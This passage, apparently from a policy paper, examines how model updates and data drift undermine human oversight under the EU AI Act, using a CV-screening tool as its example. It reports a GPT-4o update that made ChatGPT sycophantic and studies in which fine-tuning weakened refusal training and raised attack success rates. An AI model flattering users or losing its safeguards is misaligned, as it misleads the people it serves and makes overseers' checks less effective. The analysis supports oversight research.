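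For an overseer, though, changed behaviour can do as much damage as lost ability. The audit measured the tool's output with a fixed prompt, and the recruiter sees that output, not what the model could do with a better prompt. Suppose the CV software expects a bare number and the new model returns a sentence containing the number. The software might record no score and rank the applicant last, although the model judged the CV correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point, warning that products built on a model can break when its behaviour changes and that users get little comfort from hearing that the ability is still there. Explanations can change as well. GPT-4's responses to sensitive questions shrank from over 600 characters to about 140, partly because it gave fewer reasons for refusing. An overseer who relied on written reasons to interpret an output, as Article 14(4)(c) envisages,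 would have had less information.

### Gains and losses on individual cases

On the medical questions, accuracy fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of the answers differed between versions. An average shows only the balance of gains and losses. For any population P,

R(f₁, P) − R(f₀, P) = P(f₀ right, f₁ wrong) − P(f₀ wrong, f₁ right).

Researchers call it a negative flip when the new version gets wrong a case that the old version got right. On the CV tool's 2028 test set, the audited version made 80 errors and the running version makes 70, a one-point improvement. The same improvement could come from correcting 10 errors and adding none, or from correcting 45 and adding 35. In the second scenario, half of the running version's errors would be new, and it would get wrong 35 of the 920 cases the audited version got right, a negative flip rate of 3.8%.

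Recent evidence suggests that mixed results are normal. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three successive OpenAI models by asking each one the same 900 benchmark questions 50 times. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a statistical test. When they randomly shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, they almost never found a change.

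| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
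| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Almost all of the final loss in the table came from formatting. When Xu and Wu used a looser scoring rule that ignored surface formatting, the 3.9-point drop shrank to 0.04. The full drop would affect software that needs its input in an exact format, but a person reading the answers would hardly notice it. The shares in the table do not describe upgrades in general, because Xu and Wu studied a single vendor and deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models did neither almost perfectly nor very badly.

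A quick retest also missed most of the reliable losses in their data. When they drew only one answer per question from each model, as a provider in a hurry might, they caught 87 of the 202 reliable losses across all comparisons, including the direct move from GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol. They also flagged 88 apparent losses that the full data did not confirm, so a flagged case was about as likely to be noise as a real regression. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from one of Anthropic's models passed every test one day and failed one the next, which it takes as a sign of a silent change in infrastructure. Ordinary randomness could explain a single failure just as well.

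Providers would like to know in advance which answers an update will change. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign in the models' responses that worked in every setting. For now, a provider has to test the new version on cases with known answers.

### Fine-tuning and safety behaviour

Developers train general-purpose models to refuse harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes such a model for its own field can unintentionally weaken that training, even with harmless examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two general question-and-answer datasets, after removing anything related to safety. Each fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of 440 unsafe requests than the original did. Fine-tuning a model on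 its own answers to the same questions had a much smaller effect, so the new content probably mattered more than the act of fine-tuning.

*SafeGene* (2026) reports a more moderate average effect. Across five model families and four ordinary tasks, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 32% to 40%. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made several models less safe but one consistently safer.

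Some of the reported damage may be measurement error. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, adapted three small models to healthcare, law and finance in 216 training runs. Standard fine-tuning raised the attack success rate of the models with safety training by only 3.3 points on average and 10.3 at most. An earlier analysis had appeared to show one model's safety collapsing, because the program used to detect refusals searched for phrases such as "I can't" and missed them when the model used a curly apostrophe. Paramkusham also tried three ways of preserving safety during fine-tuning, and none made the models with safety training harder to misuse. Mixing safety examples into the training data raised the attack success rate by 9.6 points on average, so attempted repairs need testing like any other update.

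A CV tool seldom receives harmful requests, so the refusal results apply to it only by analogy. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) is more relevant because it reports that fine-tuning a model on programming exercises improved its Python but also increased its stereotype bias. A provider that fine-tuned its CV tool and rechecked only its accuracy could miss a similar change.

The company that did the fine-tuning is mainly responsible for finding such problems. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeTune* that the weakness is in the modified copy, not in the model the original developer released. The developer's safety report is still accurate for the original model, but it does not cover the modified one.

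### Between the audit and the release

An audit can be out of date on the day the product goes on sale if the provider retrains the model after the audit and ships the result, even with the same data and settings. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Some of that spread comes from randomness in the answers, but the audited and shipped models would still be different. Compressing the weights to save money has a similar effect. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments by Kumar and others which suggest that very strong compression makes a model easier to misuse.

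Many providers also test new versions on live users. In an A/B test, a company sends a random share of users to the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Schnurr describes this as common practice and notes that it is unclear how the AI Act treats it. During such a test, two recruiters in the same office could be overseeing different versions of the system.

Even testing each change separately is not enough, because changes can interact. The best-documented example is an update to ChatGPT.

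### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

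Before release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small A/B test liked it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version, known internally as HH, was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns.

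The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later conceded that its release notes had not given enough information about the changes.

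The version OpenAI restored, called GG, also had a sycophancy problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Rolling back an update therefore also restores any faults the earlier version had.

ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and anyone could recognise the flattery in a single conversation. A harmful change in the CV tool would be harder to notice. If the tool began to rank older applicants lower, each recruiter would still see a plausible shortlist. No recruiter could spot the pattern from one vacancy, and the rejected applicants would never see the ranking.

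### An update in one system, a shift in the next

Schnurr gives the example of an invented hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery. System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk. System C monitors patients' vital signs on the ward and warns staff when they worsen, with tighter alert limits for patients in A's high-risk class. System D helps allocate beds and takes C's estimates into account.

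The provider of A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The provider had described this kind of change in advance, so the recalibration probably needs no new assessment. Nobody changes B or C, but both now receive risk scores that can lie outside the range on which their makers validated them.

Suppose, for example, that A used to give a group of 80-year-old patients a 12% risk of dying within 30 days, although only 8% of them died. C applies its tight limits to anyone above 10%, so it used them for this group. After the recalibration, A correctly gives them 8%, and C switches to loose limits. C now warns the nurses later, although the patients are as frail as before. Whether this harms anyone depends on whether the tight limits were helping these patients, which neither A's tests nor C's original tests can show.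 D then receives altered estimates from C and may move some of these patients out of intensive care sooner.

A's update causes distribution shift for C. Fewer elderly patients now arrive with a high-risk label, so C's inputs have changed. The label's meaning has also changed, since A may now give a low-risk label to a patient it would have rated as high-risk a month earlier. Both P(x) and P(y | x) have therefore changed for C, which makes this a mixture of covariate shift and concept drift. C could perform worse than its assessment indicates even if its provider checks the software and finds it identical to the assessed version.

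Schnurr finds that the AI Act largely does not address how companies in such a chain should tell each other about changes. The hospital is the only party that can see all four systems. Before switching to the new version of A, it could test the whole chain on past patients' records and compare the new alerts with the earlier ones, but only if it had kept the records and the vendors allowed the test.

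### The cost of freezing a system

A cautious deployer that responds to these risks by asking its provider not to change the audited version also keeps that version's faults. An employer that froze the CV tool would lose the 2-point gain that the new language model brought on the 2029 applications. An unchanged system can also get worse, as the forecasting models that Vela and colleagues studied did. The recalibration of System A corrected an error about elderly patients, and a hospital that refused it would have gone on using risk scores it knew to be wrong.

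Some safety problems also need updates to fix them. Chen and colleagues tried a popular jailbreak on the March and June versions of GPT-4, and the share of harmful questions answered fell from 78% to 31%. ChatGPT remained sycophantic after the rollback of April 2025. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford University found GPT-5 better than its predecessor at detecting mental health problems.

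Returning to an old version can also introduce errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared models that judge whether a document answers a search query, a task similar to matching CVs to vacancies. When Meta's Llama 3 was replaced with Llama 3.1, 6.7% of the judgements that the older model had got right became wrong. Moving back made 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements wrong.

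For these reasons, Schnurr argues that regulators should not define a substantial modification so broadly that the prospect of a new assessment deters providers from improving their systems. CERRE's members include companies with an interest in that conclusion, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the series the paper appeared in. The argument is still strong, because a rule that makes every update expensive also makes correcting errors expensive. The Act's transitional rule already gives providers of older tools a reason to leave them unchanged.

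A provider may not be able to freeze a tool that depends on a rented model. As Xu and Wu note, vendors retire old models on published schedules, and customers have to move to a newer version or lose access. The provider of the CV tool can keep its own prompt, filters and cut-off unchanged for years, but it can use the 2028 language model only as long as the vendor offers it.

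## What shift does to the person overseeing the system

When a vendor replaces the language model inside the CV tool, the recruiter keeps the habits and expectations formed on the old version, such as which applicants to double-check, what a score of 70 usually means, and how often the tool goes wrong. Drift and updates mostly damage those of the five capacities in Article 14(4) that depend on this kind of knowledge. Some of the others need little more than a working button.

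### The five capacities in turn

Under point (a) an overseer must understand the system's limits, which they learn from the instructions, from training and from months of use. All three reflect the system as it was. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, examine what happens when the system then changes. Update opacity, a term Hatherley coined earlier, occurs when expert users cannot tell why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. They say it can arise when nobody recorded what changed, when the record is in technical files the user never opens, or when the user has the record but cannot use it, like a doctor in acute care with no time to read update notes. A note to recruiters that the CV tool has "an improved language model" would be true but would not reveal that the tool has lost its weakness on career breaks and gained another.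 Drift comes with no note, because nobody changed the software.

The overseer can still do part of the other task in point (a), spotting anomalies. A recruiter will notice a missing score, or a sentence where a number should be, whichever version is running. But the recruiter cannot tell from a plausible ranking that the system is wrong more often than it used to be.

Point (b) concerns automation bias. A recruiter who learned about over-reliance in 2028 still knows about it in 2029, but resisting it takes a reason to doubt a particular output. People tend to carry their trust in an old version over to a new one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and others showing that users often keep their trust even when an update lowers performance. Drift may be a worse problem than updates. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin studied how people rely on a model when its inputs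 change. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports their surprising finding that people relied on the model more on unfamiliar kinds of cases, where it performed worse. People may have done so because they found those cases harder too.

Point (c), interpreting the output correctly, is probably the most vulnerable to shift. A sepsis score of 20 meant one thing in Michigan and another at Emory. A score's meaning can also change for the same recruiter after an update or a change in the base rate, like the earlier fall in the share of suitable applicants.

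After a shift, the product at least still provides the functions that points (d) and (e) require. Stopping the system takes little knowledge of the version, although deciding to stop it draws on the same evidence as point (a). But a halt may no longer leave the system in a safe state, as the Act requires. If an update lets a hiring agent write to candidates and book interviews, a halt that used to be harmless may leave only half the candidates with an invitation.

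Declining to use an output is different, because it is a choice about a single case. The value of an override depends on how well the overseer knows when to use it. A recruiter who overrides at random will reverse good rankings along with bad ones, and a recruiter with outdated knowledge will override in the wrong cases.

### A better system and a worse outcome

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases, and the overseer has learned that it does badly on one group of 200, such as applicants with career breaks. The overseer checks that group, catching three out of four errors, and lets the rest through. Then the provider ships a more accurate version whose errors fall elsewhere, but the overseer keeps checking the same group.

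| Out of 1,000 cases | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the system makes | 100 | 70 |
| Of these, in the group the overseer checks | 80 | 20 |
| Of these, in all other cases | 20 | 50 |
| Errors the overseer catches | 60 | 15 |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 55 |

The system's error rate fell from 10% to 7%, and the rate of errors that reach applicants rose from 4% to 5.5%. If E is the number of system errors, s the share of them in the checked group and c the share of those that the overseer catches, then

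errors that get through = E × (1 − s × c).

Version 1 makes 100 errors, 80 of them in the group the overseer checks. The overseer catches 75% of those 80, which leaves 40 errors uncaught. Version 2 makes 70 errors, but only 20 are in the checked group, so the same overseer leaves 55 uncaught. An audit of the system measures only total errors, which fell from 100 to 70. Version 2 would have left 40 errors uncaught, as version 1 did, only if 40 of its 70 errors had been in the checked group.

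Drift can do the same without any update, if the cases the system gets wrong move out of the group the overseer watches. The overseer found 60 errors among the 200 cases they checked in version 1 and finds 15 in version 2, so the tool misleadingly appears to them to be four times better. They might reasonably respond by checking less, and if they caught only 10 of the 20 errors in the group they watch, 60 errors would get through overall.

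Telling the overseer where the new errors are would help a lot. If they moved their checking to the other cases and still caught three out of four of the errors there, only 32 or 33 errors would remain, fewer than with version 1. But those 50 errors are among 800 cases, so unless the provider said more precisely where to look, the overseer would spend four times as long reading.

The example leaves out cases in which the overseer overturns a correct output. Real overseers do this too, and including these cases would add errors in both columns.

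### Experiments with updated systems

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this on people in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a short version of their conference paper *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They hired online workers to sort 150 box-like objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI called Marvin. For each object, the worker could accept Marvin's recommendation or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so workers who accepted everything would break even on average, as would those who computed everything. The only way to earn money was to learn when Marvin failed, for instance on objects that were both blue and square. The researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so nobody could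 get better at the task itself.

After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group of workers the update left the pattern of errors in place, for another it only removed errors, and for a third it introduced new ones. Updates that only removed errors improved the team's score. Teams whose update introduced new errors scored lower than teams whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because the workers had to learn the pattern again.

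Under this game's payoffs, outdated knowledge of the system can be worse than none. Over 100 objects, a worker who knows the 80% version perfectly accepts the 80 correct recommendations, computes the other 20 and earns 320 cents. Perfect knowledge of the 85% version would earn 340. In the worst case, all of the new version's errors fall outside the old pattern and the worker does not adjust. They then accept 80 recommendations, of which 65 are right and 15 wrong, and earn 260 − 240 = 20 cents. A newcomer who accepted all of the new version's recommendations would earn 100.

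The game differs greatly from hiring. The workers saw the result of every decision at once, whereas a recruiter may wait months. The immediate feedback made relearning about as easy as it could be, and the workers' scores did recover. A recruiter, however, knows something about applicants and can catch errors by reading their applications, while the workers had no way to judge an object themselves.

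Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. This is one minus the negative flip rate, so the CV tool's negative flip rate of 3.8% would give a compatibility of about 96%. The researchers trained two common types of model on 200 examples and again on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. The AUROC rose in all six combinations of model and task, and compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. The jump from 200 to 5,000 examples is much larger than most real updates, so these scores are probably lower than a provider would usually see.

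Their remedy is to penalise new errors during retraining. Ordinary training minimises a loss L, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. They minimise L + λ × D, where D is the loss on only the cases the old version got right and λ sets how much those cases matter. Compatibility improved with little loss of accuracy up to a point, after which each further gain reduced accuracy more. Because users differ in which cases they trust a system on, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) fitted the penalty to individual users. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users.

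Few providers of hiring tools could use this remedy directly. A provider that rents its language model has no say in how the vendor trains it, and can only choose among the versions on offer or adjust its own prompt and cut-off. But it can always tell users when the model changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* cites a study by Pareek and others in which merely notifying users of a change helped to repair trust after failures. That is not quite what an overseer needs, since restored trust may be misplaced. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that notices about every change would soon become noise. They propose that the provider track several measured properties of the system and tell users when a change is large enough to affect how they should rely on the output, even if the system still meets every legal requirement. They leave each provider to justify its own thresholds, which is the hardest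 part.

### How much one person can notice

If no one tells the overseer about the change, they have to detect it from the cases. Suppose the audit found an error rate of 5%, the true rate has since doubled to 10%, and the overseer eventually learns the right answer in every case. How many cases would they need to see to detect the increase?

Chance alone makes the count of errors go up and down, so the overseer needs a rule for raising the alarm. Two numbers describe how good the rule is. The false-alarm rate is the chance of raising the alarm when the rate is still 5%, and a conventional choice is 5%. Power is the chance of raising it when the rate really is 10%, and a conventional choice is 80%. The test is one-sided, since the overseer is looking only for a rise. The number of cases required is

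n = [ (z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

with p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.10. The square roots measure how much a single case's result (right or wrong) varies at each error rate, 0.218 at 5% and 0.300 at 10%. An average over n cases varies less, by a factor of √n. The numbers z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 come from the bell curve, which a value exceeds by that many standard deviations 5% and 20% of the time. The alarm line has to lie far enough above 5% to avoid false alarms and far enough below 10% to catch a real rise, and the formula gives the smallest n at which both fit. Here

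n = [ (1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.300) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 150.

The alarm line is at about 7.9%, or 12 errors in 150 cases. The expected number of errors is 7.5 if nothing has changed and 15 if the rate has doubled. At 20 cases a week, 150 cases take seven and a half weeks, and an exact calculation, without the bell curve, requires somewhat more cases. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% would take about 820 cases, or 41 weeks. By the same formula, detecting the CV tool's rise from 8% to 13% takes 213 cases, or almost eleven weeks, by which time the provider may have shipped another version.

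These figures overstate how well an overseer can detect a shift. They treat the audited error rate as exact, although 80 errors in 1,000 left a margin of 1.7 percentage points either way. They also depend on the overseer checking only once, at the end, and an overseer who recounts every week will raise more false alarms. Most importantly, they depend on outcomes being known, but a recruiter learns how the people hired turn out and almost nothing about the people rejected. If one application in ten leads to a hire, 20 applications a week yield two outcomes, and 150 outcomes take about a year and a half. Those outcomes also come mostly from applicants the tool ranked high, so they cannot show whether it has begun to reject good ones.

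Ten recruiters with full outcomes could reach 150 cases within a week if someone pooled their results. Pooling them is a job for the employer or the provider, with automated drift alarms where they exist. People seem to respond to such signals. In a user study for *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), participants trusted a prediction less when a low confidence score marked the input as unlike the training data.

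### Automation bias and rare errors

The calculation so far assumes that the overseer records every error they could have seen, but in practice people adopt some of the system's errors. Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* describes an experiment in which clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were in each. They saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Compared with working alone, their accuracy rose by 4.4 points with the standard model and its explanations, and fell by more than 11 points with the biased one. Explanations did not meaningfully protect them from the biased model's errors. An update that biases a model against some group could similarly reduce the accuracy of clinicians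 who had good reason to trust the previous version.

In *CRiDiT*, a small study from September 2026, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi built a chatbot that estimates at each step how far its user trusts it, mostly from whether the user accepts its answers and partly from the user's own ratings. They ran fifteen sessions on hiring, financial and legal tasks. When users trusted the chatbot too much, correcting its output brought their trust closer to the right level in all six observed cases, although the design had prescribed explanations for that situation. The evidence is weak because the study was small and used its own measure of trust, but the result fits the clinicians' experience with explanations.

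People who rarely learn outcomes need some other basis for trust. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, ran three randomised experiments on the cues people use instead, including how often the model agreed with them. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) summarises the result as people relying on rules of thumb that can lead to both too much reliance and too little. Agreement is a particularly poor guide after a shift. A new version may agree with the recruiter on every obvious CV and differ only on the doubtful ones, where the recruiter has no firm opinion to compare it with.

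A chatbot can also create agreement by repeating the user's own mistakes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items in survival scenarios with an assistant's help. The more of a user's mistakes the assistant repeated, the worse its advice was. The study also tested a lesson in AI literacy. Neither the lesson nor the change from before it to after it had a significant effect on the accuracy of the final rankings; only the accuracy of the user's first attempt did. This is one experiment with one kind of lesson, but it gives some reason to doubt any reading of Article 14(4)(b) under which telling people about automation bias would be enough.

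Rare errors make oversight harder. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, by Baum, Kiener, Langer and Laux, draws on decades of research into people who supervise automated machinery. It describes monitoring as the hardest part of that job to keep up, because people's attention drifts, they get used to odd events and they become less vigilant. In the 1,000-case example, two in five of the cases the overseer checked under version 1 contained an error. Under version 2, one in ten of the checked cases does, and one in fourteen of all cases. The table assumed that the overseer would still catch three errors out of four after the update. If people check less carefully when they seldom find errors, the figure of 55 missed errors is too low. A more accurate system can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch, even when they occur in the same places as before.

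### Green's critique and the replies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), which predates the AI Act, surveys 41 policies and argues that they share two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and do not reliably improve the combined decision. Second, because the policies assume otherwise, they lend legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency or vendor can answer any criticism by pointing to the person overseeing the system, who then takes the blame. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit the plan to public review before adopting it.

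Green's argument does not depend on shift, but shift strengthens its first half, because an overseer who struggles with a stable system will do worse with one whose errors change. Shift also creates a problem for Green's remedy. Evidence gathered before adoption that oversight works covers only one version of the system and one mix of cases, as do the provider's accuracy figures.

The main disagreement is over whether overseers fail because they are human or because of conditions that someone could change. Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker take the second view and borrow signal detection theory, a method psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. It separates two things that a simple catch rate mixes up. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs. Response bias is how readily they call something an error when in doubt.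 If H is the share of errors the overseer flags and F the share of correct outputs they flag by mistake, sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. An overseer who flags 75% of errors and 10% of correct outputs has d′ = 0.67 + 1.28 = 1.95. One who flags 75% of everything catches just as many errors and has d′ = 0, since they cannot tell the two apart.

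An update that changes where the system makes errors lowers the overseer's sensitivity, or ability to tell correct outputs from mistakes, because the signs the overseer learned no longer go with mistakes. A warning about automation bias mostly makes people more suspicious in general, which changes their response bias, or overall tendency to accept or reject outputs, but not their sensitivity. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also see a danger in response bias. Providers who fear a fine might encourage overseers to reject too much, which would harm applicants whose good rankings were thrown out.

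Measuring an overseer's sensitivity requires agreement on which outputs are errors, because otherwise nobody can count the ones the overseer missed. In hiring, there may be no such agreement. Laux and Ruschemeier retell an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which a provider treats selection as fair if every group's rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer may reasonably decide that nothing unfair happened. The overseer also has to respect EU anti-discrimination law, which has relied less on fixed ratios than on context.

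Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers should not read the awareness requirement in Article 14(4)(b) as merely a duty to print a warning, because Article 14(1) demands effective oversight and a warning that changes nothing is not effective. They add that Article 14 addresses the provider, although many causes of automation bias, such as workload and time pressure, lie with the deployer. They find a plausible duty for deployers in Article 26(2). Enforcement would be hard, since one bad decision does not prove a bias. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could, for example, check time stamps for signs of inattention. A log showing that a recruiter approved forty shortlists in ten minutes would be useful evidence whichever version of the tool was in use.

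*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* concedes more to Green. It accepts that waiting for an output and then reacting is fragile in practice even with ordinary systems, and that reviewing an AI agent's every step would defeat the purpose of having one. It proposes moving much of the oversight to before and after the run. Beforehand, the person responsible writes down the rules and limits within which the agent may act and when it must hand over to a human. Afterwards, they inspect what it did and revise the rules. The paper's example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, answering routine messages and passing on the rest.

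Rules written in advance can go out of date too. A rule that refers every applicant who scores between 40 and 60 to a person will refer few applicants if a new model rarely gives scores in that range. Having a person read one in ten rejected applications, chosen at random, works under any model version and any mix of vacancies because it doesn't depend on assumptions about where the errors are. However, reviewers have to read more applications to find each error, since most of those in a random sample will have been rejected correctly. Random review seems the better choice wherever the deployer cannot control or even see the updates.

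These replies come from a small group of researchers (Langer, Baum and Laux each worked on at least two of them), and none reports a trial in which real overseers kept catching errors through a series of updates. They show that the failure Green expects is not inevitable, but not that a given hiring office can avoid it.

### Testing whether oversight works

Green's demand for evidence and the word "effective" in Article 14 both raise the question of how to test oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range of tests from checklists to experiments. A checklist covers whether the overseer has been trained and made aware of automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. It takes few resources, but every answer can be yes even if the overseer catches no bad outputs. In an experiment, researchers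 record whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly while working with the system for a set period. This takes time and people trained in such studies, and the results may not apply to other workplaces. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using experiments where the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible.

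For the CV tool, an experiment might give recruiters 200 past applications with known answers, including some that the tool misjudged. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out what to count. The recruiter first judges each application alone and then sees the tool's advice. When the recruiter was right and the tool wrong, changing the answer is over-reliance and keeping it is correct self-reliance. When the recruiter was wrong and the tool right, changing the answer is correct reliance on the AI and keeping it is under-reliance. Only cases where the two initially disagree can be used to measure reliance, so a provider needs many more test cases than it might expect. It should also keep the tool's error rate realistic. The JAMA study used a biased model for half of the AI-assisted cases, which suits an experiment on bias but provides little evidence about vigilance when errors are rare.

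The share of errors an overseer catches can fall sharply after an update. In the 1,000-case example, a test on version 1 would find that the overseer catches 60 of 100 errors. On version 2 the same person, working just as carefully, catches 15 of 70, or 21%, though every box on the checklist is still ticked. The test would also have found that the overseer catches 75% of errors in the group they check and none elsewhere, and those figures might still hold. A provider that recorded results by group could test the new version alone, without the overseer, see where its errors fall and work out that the overseer would now catch about 15. That would be much cheaper than a new experiment with people, and enough to show that the overseers needed new instructions.

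The shortcut relies on people behaving the same way with the new version, which is doubtful. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tried something similar with forecasting questions and other data. It learned how best to combine human and AI judgements on some topics, then applied the formula to a topic it had left out. The relationship between the human and AI judgements could vary by topic in ways that were hard to predict. An employer moving from office to warehouse hiring can expect the same problem. Langer and colleagues ask whether to repeat the experiment after each update or change of staff, but don't answer. A reasonable compromise would be to recalculate after every update and repeat the experiment when the recalculated catch rate drops noticeably or the kind of case changes.

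A European standard could settle some of this. In December 2025, AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), interim advice from the Spanish AI supervisory agency, still referred to a draft that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. Human oversight now has its own part, the draft European standard prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for the draft, lists 7 August 2026 as the publication date and 7 October as the end of the public comment period. Following a draft does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. A parallel international draft with guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, finished its comment period in February, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

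The European draft's table of contents follows Article 14(4) closely. It lists clauses on awareness of automation bias, tools and training material for interpreting output, and functions to disregard, override and reverse an output and bring the system to a safe state. It distinguishes reviewing outputs afterwards, stepping in after an alert and monitoring continuously. It also lists a clause, less than a page long, on testing for automation bias. Testing goes beyond the awareness that Article 14(4)(b) mentions and comes close to what Laux and Ruschemeier call a possible "gold standard", though they doubted that standards bodies would want to prescribe such costly tests for every high-risk system.

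No heading in the draft mentions updates, drift or repeated tests. A duty to reassess oversight after a change would most likely appear in the clause on reviewing oversight assignments, and the comment period was a chance to ask for one. The draft is also intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The employer in the example only uses the tool, but the employer is the one who knows that the warehouse jobs have arrived, how many CVs each recruiter reads in an hour and whether anyone has retrained the recruiters since 2028.

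## Monitoring for drift after release

A monitoring system can pool the applications of every employer that uses the tool, so it can detect changes that one recruiter would need months or years to notice. It can also track things no recruiter looks at, such as the distribution of CV lengths over thousands of applications. The available methods differ mainly in whether they need to know the right answers.

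| Method | What it needs from live use | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing inputs | Inputs only | Independent cases | Few false alarms in a single planned check | Many alarms are harmless, and concept drift raises none |
| Estimating accuracy | Inputs and the model's confidence | Confidence relates to correctness as it did in the audit | Nothing in general | New kinds of cases, concept drift |
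| Sequential tests of the error rate | True outcomes for some cases | Independent cases, and outcomes from a fair sample of them | A small chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone looks | Slow, and useless where outcomes are missing |

### Comparing the inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one numerical feature, such as the length of a CV. For every length v, let F₀(v) be the share of audited CVs with at most v words and F₁(v) the same share among recent CVs. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

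D = max over v of |F₁(v) − F₀(v)|

Suppose the provider compares the 1,000 CVs in its 2028 test set with 500 recent ones.

| Length | Share of 2028 test set | Share of recent CVs | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 words | 10% | 24% | 14 |
| Up to 400 words | 35% | 52% | 17 |
| Up to 600 words | 65% | 76% | 11 |
| Up to 800 words | 88% | 92% | 4 |

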